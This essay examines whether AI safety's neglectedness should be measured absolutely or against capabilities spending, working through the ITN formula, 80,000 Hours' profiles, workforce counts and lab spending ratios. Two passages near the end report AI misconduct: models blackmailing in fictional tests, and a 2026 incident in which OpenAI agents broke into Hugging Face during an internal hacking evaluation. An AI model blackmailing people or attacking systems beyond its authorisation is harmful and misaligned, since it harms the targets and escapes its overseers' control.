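# Absolute and relative neglectedness: should AI safety be measured on its own or against spending on AI capabilities?

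## What neglectedness measures and where spending on capabilities could enter

People who compare charitable causes use "neglectedness" to mean how few resources a problem already receives. They care about it because the first donors and researchers usually take the best opportunities, so later money achieves less. One common argument for working on AI safety (research and policy work meant to reduce severe harm from AI) is that few people work on it.

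That argument has become harder to apply. Suppose, with invented round figures, that yearly spending on AI safety doubles from $50 million to $100 million, while spending on AI capabilities (making AI systems more able) quadruples from $10 billion to $40 billion. Safety's absolute neglectedness has fallen, because the field has twice the money it had. Its neglectedness relative to capabilities has risen, because capabilities spending has gone from 200 times safety spending to 400 times. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither directly measures what one more dollar would achieve (its marginal value), which is what a donor choosing between safety and another cause wants to know.

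### The formula

The usual tool for such choices is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, or ITN. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, credit the framework to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours made it quantitative. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks the value of an extra dollar into three ratios:

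good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

80,000 Hours calls these three factors scale, solvability and neglectedness, and other writers call the first two importance and tractability. The share of the problem solved is the denominator of one factor and the numerator of another, as is the percentage increase in resources. Both cancel when the factors are multiplied, leaving good done per extra dollar.

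Suppose two problems differ only in funding. For each, solving 1 percent of the problem does 1,000 units of good, and a 1 percent increase in resources solves 0.1 percent of it. An extra $1 million increases the resources of a $50 million field by 2 percent, which solves 0.2 percent of the problem and does 200 units of good. The same $1 million increases the resources of a $1 billion field by 0.1 percent, which solves 0.01 percent and does 10 units. The twentyfold gap comes entirely from the last ratio, the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar, which depends only on the size of the field. If W is the amount already spent on the problem, one more dollar is a proportional increase of 1/W.

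Because everything cancels, the formula is true by definition. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out the drawback that definitions this exact make the product equal to expected value, so the three factors are no longer rules of thumb, and that people probably don't apply the factors so exactly in practice.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale on which two points represent a factor of ten. A problem that receives $100 million a year gets 6 points for neglectedness, and one that receives $1 billion gets 4. On that scale, the doubling of safety spending lowers the field's score by about 0.6 of a point. 80,000 Hours treats a difference of 3 points or less in the total as a close call and has reasonable confidence only at 4 points, a hundredfold difference. So a doubling of the safety budget would rarely settle a comparison between causes.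 Even if the quadrupling of capabilities spending counted entirely in safety's favour, it would add only 1.2 points.

### Why divide by the field's own resources

The term 1/W is a useful guide to value only if the middle ratio stays roughly constant as the field grows, so that a 1 percent increase solves about the same share of the problem at $50 million as at $1 billion. Logarithmic returns have this property. Suppose the percentage of the problem solved is X = a log W, where log is the natural logarithm and the constant a reflects how hard the problem is. The progress made by one more dollar is then the derivative, a/W. If a = 10, the extra $1 million solves about 0.2 percent of the problem in the smaller field and 0.01 percent in the larger, which matches the figures above. Each doubling of W then adds 6.9 percentage points to X and halves the value of the next dollar.

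The meaning of the neglectedness term, 1/W, depends on the shape of the returns. Suppose returns are linear, X = W, a case MacAskill and colleagues consider, so that the thousandth researcher achieves as much as the first. The progress from a 1 percent increase in resources is then proportional to the size of the field, which cancels the 1/W. A small field would still score high for neglectedness, but the score would carry no information about how much the next dollar would achieve. MacAskill and colleagues suggest an alternative called leverage, which is progress per dollar now divided by the average progress per dollar over the whole job. Leverage stays constant when returns are linear and falls as W grows when they diminish.

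Cotton-Barratt, who also proposed identifying neglectedness with 1/W, claims logarithmic returns only as a first approximation for areas that contain many dissimilar problems. His theoretical argument starts from a field whose problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much good solving it does. Researchers take the easy problems first. If the field has about as many problems that cost around $10 million as problems that cost around $1 million, the two groups yield similar total benefits, but the more expensive group costs ten times as much. Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore adds about the same benefit.

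He also tried a version in which researchers cannot tell easy problems from hard ones and work on all of them at once. With 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the last, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of the next unit by a factor of about 1.4. Under logarithmic returns, the factor would be 2. With 200 problems, it was 1.9. The logarithmic approximation therefore still works when researchers cannot judge difficulty, as long as plenty of problems remain.

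Real data fit loosely. The number of new drugs approved in the United States grew roughly in a straight line while the resources behind them grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns predict, though Cotton-Barratt concedes that other causes may be at work. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler which found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in new ones. AI safety is a fairly young field, so the difference matters. With square-root returns, $1 million in a $50 million field achieves about 4.5 times what it achieves in a $1 billion field, not 20 times, and doubling safety's budget costs the next dollar 29 percent of its value instead of half. (The study counted first-rate contributors against all contributors, and Cotton-Barratt doubts that this is a good stand-in for progress.)

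Making advanced AI safe might also be a problem where work brings no benefit until it is complete, in which case diminishing returns seem not to apply. Cotton-Barratt argues that when nobody knows how much work a problem needs, the *expected* benefit still often grows with the logarithm of resources, because each doubling covers another part of the plausible range of difficulty. This is an assumption for people who know little about the problem's structure, and better information should override it. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, it was clear that raising a vaccine budget from $1 million to $2 million would not protect billions of people.

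### Where capabilities spending could enter

W counts resources that go towards solving the problem. If a company spends $40 billion on more capable models, only the part that pays for safety work adds to W for AI safety. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, a 2025 forum essay on back-of-the-envelope estimates, warns against measuring a problem's importance broadly and its funding narrowly. In its example, an estimate for improving how institutions make decisions can credit the cause with the full value of better institutions but count only the people who use the cause's name for their work. An estimate for AI safety would make the same mistake if it included all severe harm from AI but counted only the budgets of independent non-profits.

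The rest of capabilities spending does not appear in 1/W. In the opening example, the neglectedness term halves because safety spending doubles, and the quadrupling of capabilities spending does not affect it. Capabilities spending can still change what a safety dollar achieves, but only through importance, tractability or the time left.

Spending on capabilities could most obviously enter through importance. If more capable systems make a catastrophe more likely, preventing one is worth more. In the example, safety's budget has doubled, so the next dollar does as much good as before only if importance times tractability has also doubled. Suppose the quadrupling of capabilities spending raised the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 10 percent and did not change tractability. The doubled risk would then offset the doubled budget, and a donor should find safety exactly as worth funding as before.

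The relative measure requires a much stronger assumption. Replacing 1/W with the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending, while holding the other terms fixed, assumes that importance times tractability grows in proportion to capabilities spending. If tractability stayed constant, quadrupling capabilities spending would have to raise a 10 percent risk to 40 percent, and quadrupling it again would have to raise the risk to 160 percent, which is impossible. Proportionality could hold over some range, but the size of the spending gap doesn't show that it does, so it needs a separate argument.

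Spending on capabilities may have the opposite effect through tractability. If it leads to more kinds of systems that change faster, doubling safety work could solve a smaller share of the problem. When 80,000 Hours redefined solvability as the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve, it suggested 10 to 100 percent for problems where progress is easy and about 1 percent where it is slow. A fall from 10 percent to 5 percent would halve the value of a safety dollar, no matter how much more was being spent on capabilities than on safety.

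80,000 Hours already uses the solvability term for a related correction, which accounts for work that helps with a problem indirectly. For example, biomedical research contributes to preventing ageing without aiming at it. 80,000 Hours leaves this research out of the resource count and lowers the solvability score instead, because doubling the direct work adds less when indirect work is already helping. Its framework has no corresponding rule for spending that makes a problem worse.

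W can mean spending per year (a flow) or everything spent up to some date (a stock), and the difference matters when time is limited. Suppose safety receives a steady $100 million a year and its work must be finished before AI reaches a certain level of capability. If that level is ten years away, the field will have had $1 billion by then. If faster capabilities spending brings it forward to five years, the field will have had $500 million. When progress depends on the logarithm of the total, an extra dollar is worth twice as much in the shorter case, although yearly safety spending is identical. This holds only if money can substitute for years. Some research has to wait for earlier results, and then a shorter deadline also reduces what doubling the budget can achieve. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle future effort, beyond considering where resources are heading as well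 as where they are now. Models that treat safety and capabilities as a race are attempts to work out which of these effects is larger.

### Three meanings of "neglected"

With the same invented figures, someone who calls AI safety neglected could mean that it receives only $100 million a year. They could also mean that it receives one dollar for every $400 spent on capabilities, or that it receives less than it should. If some model recommends $1 billion, for example, the shortfall is $900 million.

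The ratio of capabilities to safety spending, the size of the safety field, and the recommended spending on safety don't always change together. If capabilities investment stopped tomorrow, the ratio would fall to zero, the safety field would stay the same size, and the recommended spending would presumably fall. A field can also be heavily outspent without being underfunded. Building inspection costs far less than building, but that doesn't mean inspectors need the same budget as builders.

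A forum essay, *Everything is neglected*, objects to two of these uses. Saying that a cause gets less than it should is true of virtually every cause that charities work on, and since charitable giving has stayed near 2 percent of income for decades, a dollar raised for one charity usually comes from another. Saying that a cause gets less than a better-funded one is nearly as uninformative, because almost every cause does, and consumer spending offers many similar comparisons, such as the $15 billion a year Americans spend on ice cream. The essay favours comparisons between causes that a donor is choosing between, such as clean energy and food systems within climate work.

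The ice cream objection applies only partly to AI, because capabilities spending may well change the size of the problem that safety work addresses, whereas ice cream doesn't make charitable problems harder. That causal link could make the comparison informative, but the ratio alone doesn't measure how strong the link is. The shortfall has a definite meaning when the target comes from a stated model, and some economic growth models are attempts to derive such a target. A comment under *Everything is neglected* proposes a rougher version, comparing what a problem has received with what it needs. The commenter notes that climate change has received far more money than AI safety, but may or may not have received a larger share of what a solution would take.

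Any measure of neglectedness has to be translated into a claim about the value of the next dollar. Oesterheld argues that this is difficult because the curves relating money already invested to that value differ between problems in both scale and shape.

### Does the term earn its place?

John Halstead, who worked on an alternative version of the framework with the research team at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, thinks neglectedness has too much prominence. Because the units cancel, he argues, anyone who can fill in all three ratios already knows how much good an extra dollar does and has no reason to compute neglectedness separately. He would define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar. The money already in the field then becomes one of several influences on tractability, along with political opposition, the incentives to solve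 the problem and the coordination it requires. Where a direct estimate is available, he would skip the framework altogether. For example, he cites Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would do as much good as saving lives at $2.50 each. That estimate can be compared with other ways of saving lives without knowing how much the world already spends on asteroids.

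Defenders of the three-part version reply that its parts are easier to observe and check. Almost nobody can say what share of AI safety another $100 would solve, but people can at least attempt to say what doubling the field would do, and they can look up roughly how large the field is. Sceptics answer that the doubling question is no easier, since both questions require some idea of what a full solution would cost. Field size is easier to find than the slope of a returns curve, but the solvability term still has to be guessed.

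On Halstead's version, the dispute over which budget to use as the denominator looks less fundamental, because safety's own budget and the capabilities budget are both evidence about what the next dollar would do. Ease of observation is no reason to prefer safety's own budget, since capabilities budgets are observable too. The case for putting safety's own budget first is that the assumption of logarithmic returns gives a simple rule for how it affects the value of the marginal dollar, and there is no equally simple rule for the capabilities budget.

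### When a small budget is a poor guide

Even if every field has diminishing returns, a small budget does not necessarily make the next dollar valuable, because that depends on why the budget is small. Suppose the good done in a field is a log W, where a now covers importance as well as difficulty, and that a is 10 for problem A and 1 for problem B. Well-informed funders who share the donor's goal will move money between the problems until the next dollar does equal good in both, which happens when A has ten times B's budget. If A has $1 billion and B has $100 million, the neglectedness term is ten times higher for B, even though the next dollar does the same good in either. A problem may even have no funding because everyone who looked at it found nothing worth buying.

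Scoring importance and tractability separately should correct for this, because B would score lower on them, but only if the donor knows as much as the other funders do. If the other funders have seen a weakness in B that the donor has missed, B's budget is small because of that weakness, and counting the small budget in B's favour makes the donor overrate B even more.

80,000 Hours accepts the point and says neglectedness is a good proxy only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. One such reason is a difference in values. 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) argues that someone who cares about an outcome K times more than society does should, other things equal, expect work on it to be K times more effective than other investments. The argument relies on society having already spent up to the point where, by its own values, the next dollar is only just worthwhile. That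 dollar is then worth K times as much to the person who cares more. A donor who gives great weight to future generations could apply this to AI safety without knowing how much is spent on AI capabilities.

Spending on capabilities may still help explain why spending on safety is small. 80,000 Hours' rules of thumb include asking whether markets, governments or other altruists can be expected to solve a problem. Companies can charge for more capable systems, while much of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to people who never pay them. If this difference in incentives kept safety's budget down, rather than a lack of useful safety work, we would expect a large spending gap. But the gap is weak evidence for that explanation, because it would look the same if safety research were hopeless, or if it were cheap and already had enough money.

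## How 80,000 Hours changed its comparison between 2022 and 2025

In 2022, 80,000 Hours cited the gap between spending on AI capabilities and spending on safety as part of its case for working on AI risk. By 2025 it had replaced this with a comparison with environmental groups, though it still called the problem neglected.

### The 2022 profile: safety against capabilities

The summary of Benjamin Hilton's 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, covers scale, neglectedness and solvability, the three factors in the formula 80,000 Hours uses for its rankings. Hilton estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, and added that "billions were spent advancing AI capabilities". He also estimated that around 300 people were working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent and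 severe loss of power. He concluded from this that the work was very neglected.

Hilton explains in a footnote how he arrived at "billions". He started from the AI company DeepMind's 2020 expenses of around £1 billion and guessed that DeepMind accounted for about 10 percent of the world's spending on capabilities, which gives £10 billion. For an upper bound he took the AI sector's 2021 revenue, around $340 billion, and ended with a range of $1 billion to $340 billion a year. He was unsure whether to count spending on better hardware or data collection, and which AI research makes systems more dangerous. DeepMind also spent some of its money on safety work.

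Hilton wrote that even $1 billion of capabilities spending would be around 100 times what was spent on reducing the risks, but it is only 20 times $50 million. A ratio of 100 would fit the $10 million a year in Robert Wiblin's earlier edition of the profile, but Hilton doesn't say where his ratio comes from. At the top of the range, capabilities spending is 6,800 times safety spending.

The uncertainty range from 20 to 6,800 covers about 5 points on 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scale, more than the 4 points 80,000 Hours requires for a reasonably confident ranking. Hilton's 90 percent confidence interval for the number of safety workers, from 100 to 1,500, covers only 2.4 points.

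In the only edition with a visible score, Wiblin gave AI risk 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, citing "$10m of annual funding" rather than the ratio of safety to capabilities spending. On the same scale, annual funding of $50 million would score about 6.6, whether capabilities spending was $1 billion or $340 billion.

### The 2025 profile: AI risk against the environment

In 2025, 80,000 Hours replaced Hilton's profile with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which is mainly about AI systems that seek power in pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend. The new profile mentions 80,000 Hours' 2022 estimate of 300 people and cites a 2025 count of 1,100. 80,000 Hours thinks the 2025 count may be too low, and estimates that "a few thousand" people now work on major AI risks, though not all of them on power-seeking systems.

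80,000 Hours then argues that far fewer people work on AI risk than on climate change or environmental protection. Its example is the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, which has around 3,000 to 4,000 employees. A footnote gives two figures for its staff, 4,459 from Cause IQ and 3,000 from Zippia. 80,000 Hours thought these were roughly right because the Nature Conservancy says it employs over 1,000 scientists.

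Zershaaneh Qureshi makes the same comparison in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, her February 2026 companion article for 80,000 Hours. She adds the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000 staff. She also makes the conclusion about marginal value explicit, writing that AI risks are severely neglected compared with many other problems, "so each additional person working to address them can make a bigger difference".

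The 2025 profile gives no figure for capabilities spending. The companion article mentions only in passing that companies are "funnelling billions of dollars" into building AI that can compete with people at almost all cognitive tasks. Qureshi uses this spending to show that companies are trying to build such systems, and doesn't return to it when she discusses neglectedness. Both texts describe commercial pressure as a reason companies might neglect safety, so capabilities work still matters to 80,000 Hours' argument, but as a source of risk.

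80,000 Hours gives no reason for the new comparison in either text. When it introduced the new profile, it listed changes including more empirical evidence, a fuller account of how a catastrophe could unfold and an updated overview of possible solutions, but not neglectedness. In January 2023, a reader suggested that Hilton add a figure for another cause to make his headcount easier to interpret, but 80,000 Hours doesn't mention the suggestion.

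### How many people work on AI risk?

Different editions of the older profile give 300 or 400 people. For the first figure, Hilton went through the organisations in a database called AI Watch and guessed what proportion of each one's staff worked directly on existential risk from AI. He replaced it with 400 in December 2022, and in January he explained the new method. As Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, describes it, he made three estimates in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time researchers count as one person:

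- A new pass through AI Watch gave 196 people in technical safety and 151 in governance and strategy.
- An adaptation of an estimate by Gavin Leech, which included relevant academic work, gave 580 and 100.
- An adaptation of a list of safety organisations gave 267 and 81.

Hilton combined the three numbers with a geometric mean (the cube root of their product). That gives roughly 310 technical and 110 governance workers, which he rounded to 400 in total, with a 90 percent interval of 200 to 1,000. He presented this as a better estimate of the same workforce. He thought the difference between 300 and 400 was too small to affect anyone's decision, and it changes the score on 80,000 Hours' scale by only a quarter of a point.

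The 2025 count of 1,100 came from the person who had compiled the third of those sources. He searched the web, partly with Google's Gemini, for organisations doing safety work, then guessed how many full-time equivalents each one had after looking at its website, LinkedIn page and publications. In one version of the dataset, 68 active technical organisations have 620 people and 45 non-technical organisations (working on policy, governance and advocacy) have 489. He rounded these to 600 and 500. The lists include parts of AI companies (40 technical people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind) and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

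80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 might be an undercount because the analysis includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. That description is slightly too strict, since the lists also contain general AI companies and university groups, but the objection is sound. The count leaves out, for example, an academic who works on safety without belonging to a recognised safety group, or an engineer at an AI company who spends a third of the week on it. Readers also pointed out that it omitted several Chinese institutes. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical staff, while the list had 10.

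Other errors inflated the count. One organisation appeared twice, with 10 people and then with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed with 25 people, but a researcher there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of very advanced AI.

80,000 Hours has not shown how it got from 1,100 to a few thousand. Its co-founder, Benjamin Todd, told a reader that the organisation had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) but had not published them. From his own knowledge of the organisations, he was "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. His judgment is informed and probably the best available, but readers can't check it as they could a list of organisations.

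The figures are also a poor measure of the field's growth. They rise roughly tenfold, from 300 people in 2022 to a few thousand in 2025, but the 2022 estimate was deliberately narrow. Hilton excluded people who were still training, and even the time he spent writing the profile, while the later estimate covers "major AI risks" in general. The 2025 compiler's own totals, 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, are a fairer comparison, although some of that increase will come from finding more organisations. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else has changed, the next person would achieve about 36 percent of what they would have achieved in 2022. That fall matters to someone choosing a career, but they couldn't see it by comparing the field with the Nature Conservancy.

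### Does being outspent make safety work more valuable?

Hilton's figures show that far more money went to capabilities than to safety, even at the bottom of his range. They don't measure how much an extra safety researcher would achieve.

Capabilities spending may still make safety work more valuable by raising the risk, but Hilton already accounts for that under scale, where he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10 percent. The people whose estimates he drew on presumably expected companies to keep investing heavily in AI. If so, raising the neglectedness score because of that investment would count it twice. If investment later exceeded their expectations, the natural correction would be to raise the 10 percent estimate.

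The ratio also depends on classifying each project as either safety or capabilities. 80,000 Hours lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a technical safety approach. This method trains a model by rewarding answers that people prefer. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours warns that this kind of work may also make systems more capable and useful, which would speed up AI development. Spending on it could reasonably be counted on either side of the comparison.

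It isn't clear whether the imbalance in the number of people has grown. One reader of the 2025 count noted that OpenAI had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and suggested that the capabilities workforce was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for technical safety. But the 21 percent is probably too low, because the compiler assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, which inflates the counts for early years. His totals for the whole field, 400 and then 1,100, imply growth of about 40 percent a year.

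### Does having fewer people than other causes make it more valuable?

The environmental comparison is more useful to a reader choosing a career, because it shows AI risk alongside other problems they could work on. But if a few thousand people work on AI risk, the whole field is about as large as the Nature Conservancy. The claim that "far, far fewer" people work on AI risk therefore depends on how many people work for other environmental organisations, and 80,000 Hours gives no total for them.

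The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of job either. The Nature Conservancy figure includes everyone it employs. Hilton's figure of 400 includes only people doing direct work. He estimated, very tentatively, that around 800 more were in complementary roles such as support staff, and including them would have tripled his count.

Better data would probably still show that many more people work on the environment than on AI risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the numbers are 300,000 and 3,000. Adding one person then increases the AI risk workforce by a proportion 100 times larger. That person does 100 times as much good as one added to the environment only if a 1 percent increase in either workforce does the same amount of good. For that to be true, the two problems must be similar in size and in how they respond to extra work, or any differences must cancel out.

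The two problems may not respond similarly to extra effort. Wiblin thought that doubling the effort on AI risk would reduce the risk by only around 1 percent. If doubling the environmental workforce would solve 10 percent of an equally large problem, the hundredfold advantage shrinks to tenfold. In the 2025 profile, 80,000 Hours is optimistic about making progress but gives no percentage. It reports that most respondents to a 2023 survey of AI researchers thought alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the intended goals, was harder than other problems in AI.

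Differences in scale can reinforce or outweigh differences in neglectedness. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in a footnote that some serious problems, apparently including factory farming, are more neglected than AI risk "in absolute terms". It ranks AI higher largely because of the potential scale of the risks. Qureshi's inference, which begins "so each additional person", therefore also depends on 80,000 Hours' claims about how bad an AI catastrophe would be and how much can be done to prevent it.

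A headcount also can't show how many people would be enough. In the survey, 70 percent of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority, but the result doesn't show how much higher. A reader asked Hilton in 2023 whether he wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. The compiler of the 2025 count answered in October 2025 that a few thousand full-time workers seemed like the minimum, judging by what similar problems had required. By 80,000 Hours' estimate, the field may already be that large. Yet the organization considers a few thousand far fewer than the situation warrants, and it doesn't say how many would be enough.

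## The claim that safety groups spend less in a year than AI labs spend in a day

80,000 Hours had dropped its comparison with capabilities spending by 2025, but others still make similar ones. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes a yearly survey of the industry called the State of AI Report, described safety budgets as "anemic" in his launch essay for the 2025 edition (Air Street Press, 2025). He wrote that the 11 major US safety organisations would together spend $133 million in 2025, less than frontier labs (the companies that build the most advanced AI models) "burn in a day".

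A summary of Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* gives a vaguer version, in which external safety organisations have smaller annual budgets than what leading labs "collectively spend in a single day". "Collectively" suggests that the comparison is with the labs' combined spending. Neither version names the eleven groups or the labs, or gives the labs' daily spending, but readers can test the claim by working backwards from the $133 million.

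### How much the labs would have to spend

A rate of $133 million a day is about $48.5 billion a year, so the claim is true if the labs together spent more than that in 2025. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $30 billion at the start of 2026. Both companies were growing quickly, so they presumably earned less than that during 2025. To spend $48.5 billion, they would have had to spend at least $18.5 billion more than they earned. The total is plausible if it also includes other frontier developers such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but the answer depends on how much of Google's and Meta's costs one attributes to AI.

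Investors often use "burn" to mean only the cash a company spends beyond what it earns. In that sense, the claim would be much stronger, because the labs would have had to spend $133 million a day more than they earned. The word "spend" in the summary suggests that Benaich meant total spending, including salaries, computing power and the cost of running models for customers.

Benaich doesn't repeat the comparison in his launch essay for the 2026 edition, but his figures allow a rough update. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had reached $105 billion by late summer. If the two companies spent only what they earned, they would spend about $288 million a day. Even if the eleven groups had doubled their budgets since 2025, they would still spend less in a year than these two labs would in a day.

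Some of that growth in spending pays for answering customers' requests. When a law firm buys 1,000 chatbot subscriptions, the lab's costs rise and the safety groups look more heavily outspent, even if nobody has done any more research on making AI more capable. The revenue may pay for such research later, so it still matters to the risk. But measuring the effort that goes into more capable systems requires the research budget. Separating out that budget seems feasible for OpenAI at least, because *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* describes projections of the company's finances by the news outlet The Information that appear to show research and development separately.

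Capital spending by the largest technology companies is an even bigger denominator. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Benaich's figure for 2026 is almost the same, at $733 billion. Even in 2025, the four companies spent $133 million about every three hours.

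Capital spending is a poor measure of capabilities spending. Some of the money pays for data centres that run cloud storage, advertising and online shops. The equipment also lasts years, whereas safety budgets are yearly running costs. If it lasts five years, $410 billion of purchases costs about $82 billion a year, and the ratio to $133 million falls from about 3,080 to about 620. AI labs also rent computing power from some of these companies, so adding lab spending to capital spending would count some chips twice.

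Announced projects are even less certain. *State of AI Report 2025* (Benaich, 2025) describes Stargate as a proposal to invest $500 billion in US data centres over four years, and notes that announced capacity is not operating capacity. Benaich's 2026 essay compares technology companies' capital spending with the European Union's first €1 billion for large AI computing centres and warns that these are different measures, a warning that his comparison of safety groups with labs also needed.

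### What the $133 million leaves out

Eleven organisations are a small part of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counted 1,100 safety workers, covered 113 active organisations in one version, though some were parts of AI companies or governments. The eleven may be the largest US non-profits, in which case their share of the field's money would be larger than their share of its organisations, but this is hard to know without their names.

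FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, announced over $30 million in funding commitments for 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That equals more than a fifth of the $133 million, but commitments can cover several years. If FAR.AI spends the money over three years, the commitments add only about $10 million to its yearly spending.

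Adding donors' grants to these budgets would count money twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on large-scale risks, recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) puts the total at about $34 million, of which about 86 percent, or roughly $29 million, was for AI. The fund is one of FAR.AI's main supporters, so FAR.AI's $30 million may include some of its grants.

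The US government pays for some safety work too. The *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) may spend up to $10 million a year on its AI Safety Institute and had asked for a further $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. The total, $57.7 million, is a generous estimate of NIST's safety spending, because the $47.7 million had only been requested and not all AI standards work is meant to prevent severe harm.

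The $133 million also excludes governments and groups outside the United States, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Their work has become harder to identify because, as Air Street Press notes, the US and UK governments have both rebranded "safety" as "security".

Safety teams inside the labs are probably the largest omission. In his 2026 essay, Benaich describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained models on documents explaining its constitution (a statement of the values it wants its models to have) and on stories illustrating those values. Blackmail in fictional test scenarios fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. Benaich calls the result promising but says nobody has yet established whether the gains hold in real use. A count of independent groups leaves out the money Anthropic spent on this work.

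Independent groups are still worth looking at separately, because a lab's staff can't easily act as an outside check on it. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. Two independent safety groups, METR and Redwood, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after receiving accidentally impossible tasks. A donor who wants more investigations like this should care how much money independent investigators have.

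### Counting safety staff at the labs

Counting the labs' staff avoids some of the problems with using their financial accounts. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gives a "rough estimate" of how AI companies are staffed and argues that investment in safety-oriented roles looks negligible beside the money going into more powerful systems.

According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of Olson's column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have more than 11,000 employees. Olson counted roughly 373 of them working full-time on safety, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

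Mentat objects that the count has no definition of "safety", and the number depends heavily on the definition. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 85 technical safety staff at three companies, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and only 15 at OpenAI, about a thirteenth of Olson's figure. OpenAI may have hired more safety staff between the two counts, but a difference that large probably comes mostly from a broader definition. Olson's "safety-oriented roles" could include people who enforce rules on how customers use a product, whom a list of technical researchers would leave out.

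The 3.4 percent also doesn't compare safety researchers with capabilities researchers, because the 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and accountants. There are about 28 other employees for each safety employee, but if only a third of the 11,000 (a made-up share) worked on making models more capable, there would be about 10 capabilities workers for each safety worker.

The percentage can also fall while the number of safety workers rises. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates from the research group Epoch AI's staff figures that OpenAI's workforce grows 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold. If Anthropic tripled its staff while doubling its safety team, safety's share of employees would fall by a third. Other things equal, the next safety researcher would still achieve less than before, because the team would be twice as large.

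Olson's estimate is more useful for correcting the count of people in the safety field. Replacing the 85 people in the 2025 count with her 373 would raise the total from 1,100 to about 1,390. If returns are logarithmic and her broader group does comparable work, the next person to join would achieve about 79 percent of what the lower count implied. This is a smaller correction than the 3.4 percent figure suggests.

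### How the ratio changes with its boundaries

The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending depends heavily on what is counted as each. Two of the inputs below are illustrative assumptions: each of the 373 safety employees at the labs costs $1 million a year, including computing power, and half of lab spending goes to capabilities research.

| Safety spending | Capabilities spending | Ratio | Reliability |
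|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven US groups, 2025: $133 million | Total lab costs, 2025: $48.5 billion | 365 | The minimum that the claim implies; nobody has itemised the lab costs |
| The eleven groups and US government work: $191 million | Total lab costs: $48.5 billion | 255 | Includes $47.7 million that was only a request |
| The eleven groups, US government work and lab safety staff: $564 million | Total lab costs: $48.5 billion | 86 | Uses a 2026 headcount and an assumed cost per person |
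| All safety work worldwide: unknown | Total lab costs: $48.5 billion | Unknown | The total would exceed the eleven groups' $133 million |
| Eleven US groups, 2025: $133 million | Capabilities research only: $24.3 billion | 183 | Assumes half of lab costs |
| Eleven US groups, 2025: $133 million | Capital spending by four technology companies, 2025: $410 billion | 3,080 | Reported spending, but not all for AI |
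| Eleven US groups, 2025: $133 million | Capital spending by the same companies, 2026: $725 billion | 5,450 | Planned spending, compared with the previous year's safety budgets |

Dividing spending on capabilities research alone by the $564 million would give a ratio of only 43. The highest ratio in the table is more than 120 times that, although both cover roughly the same field and period.

The $564 million still leaves out other US non-profits, university groups and everyone working outside the United States, so the total for all safety work could be well above half a billion dollars a year if the assumed cost per lab employee is about right. On the capabilities side, the labs plausibly spend tens of billions of dollars a year, and there is good evidence that spending on data centres and other infrastructure is in the hundreds of billions. The most relevant figure, spending on capabilities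 research alone, is also the least certain.

For a donor who assumes logarithmic returns, raising the estimate of safety spending from $133 million to $564 million means that the next dollar achieves about 24 percent of what the narrow count implied. Replacing lab costs with capital spending multiplies the ratio of AI spending to safety spending by more than eight in 2025, but doesn't by itself change the value of that dollar.

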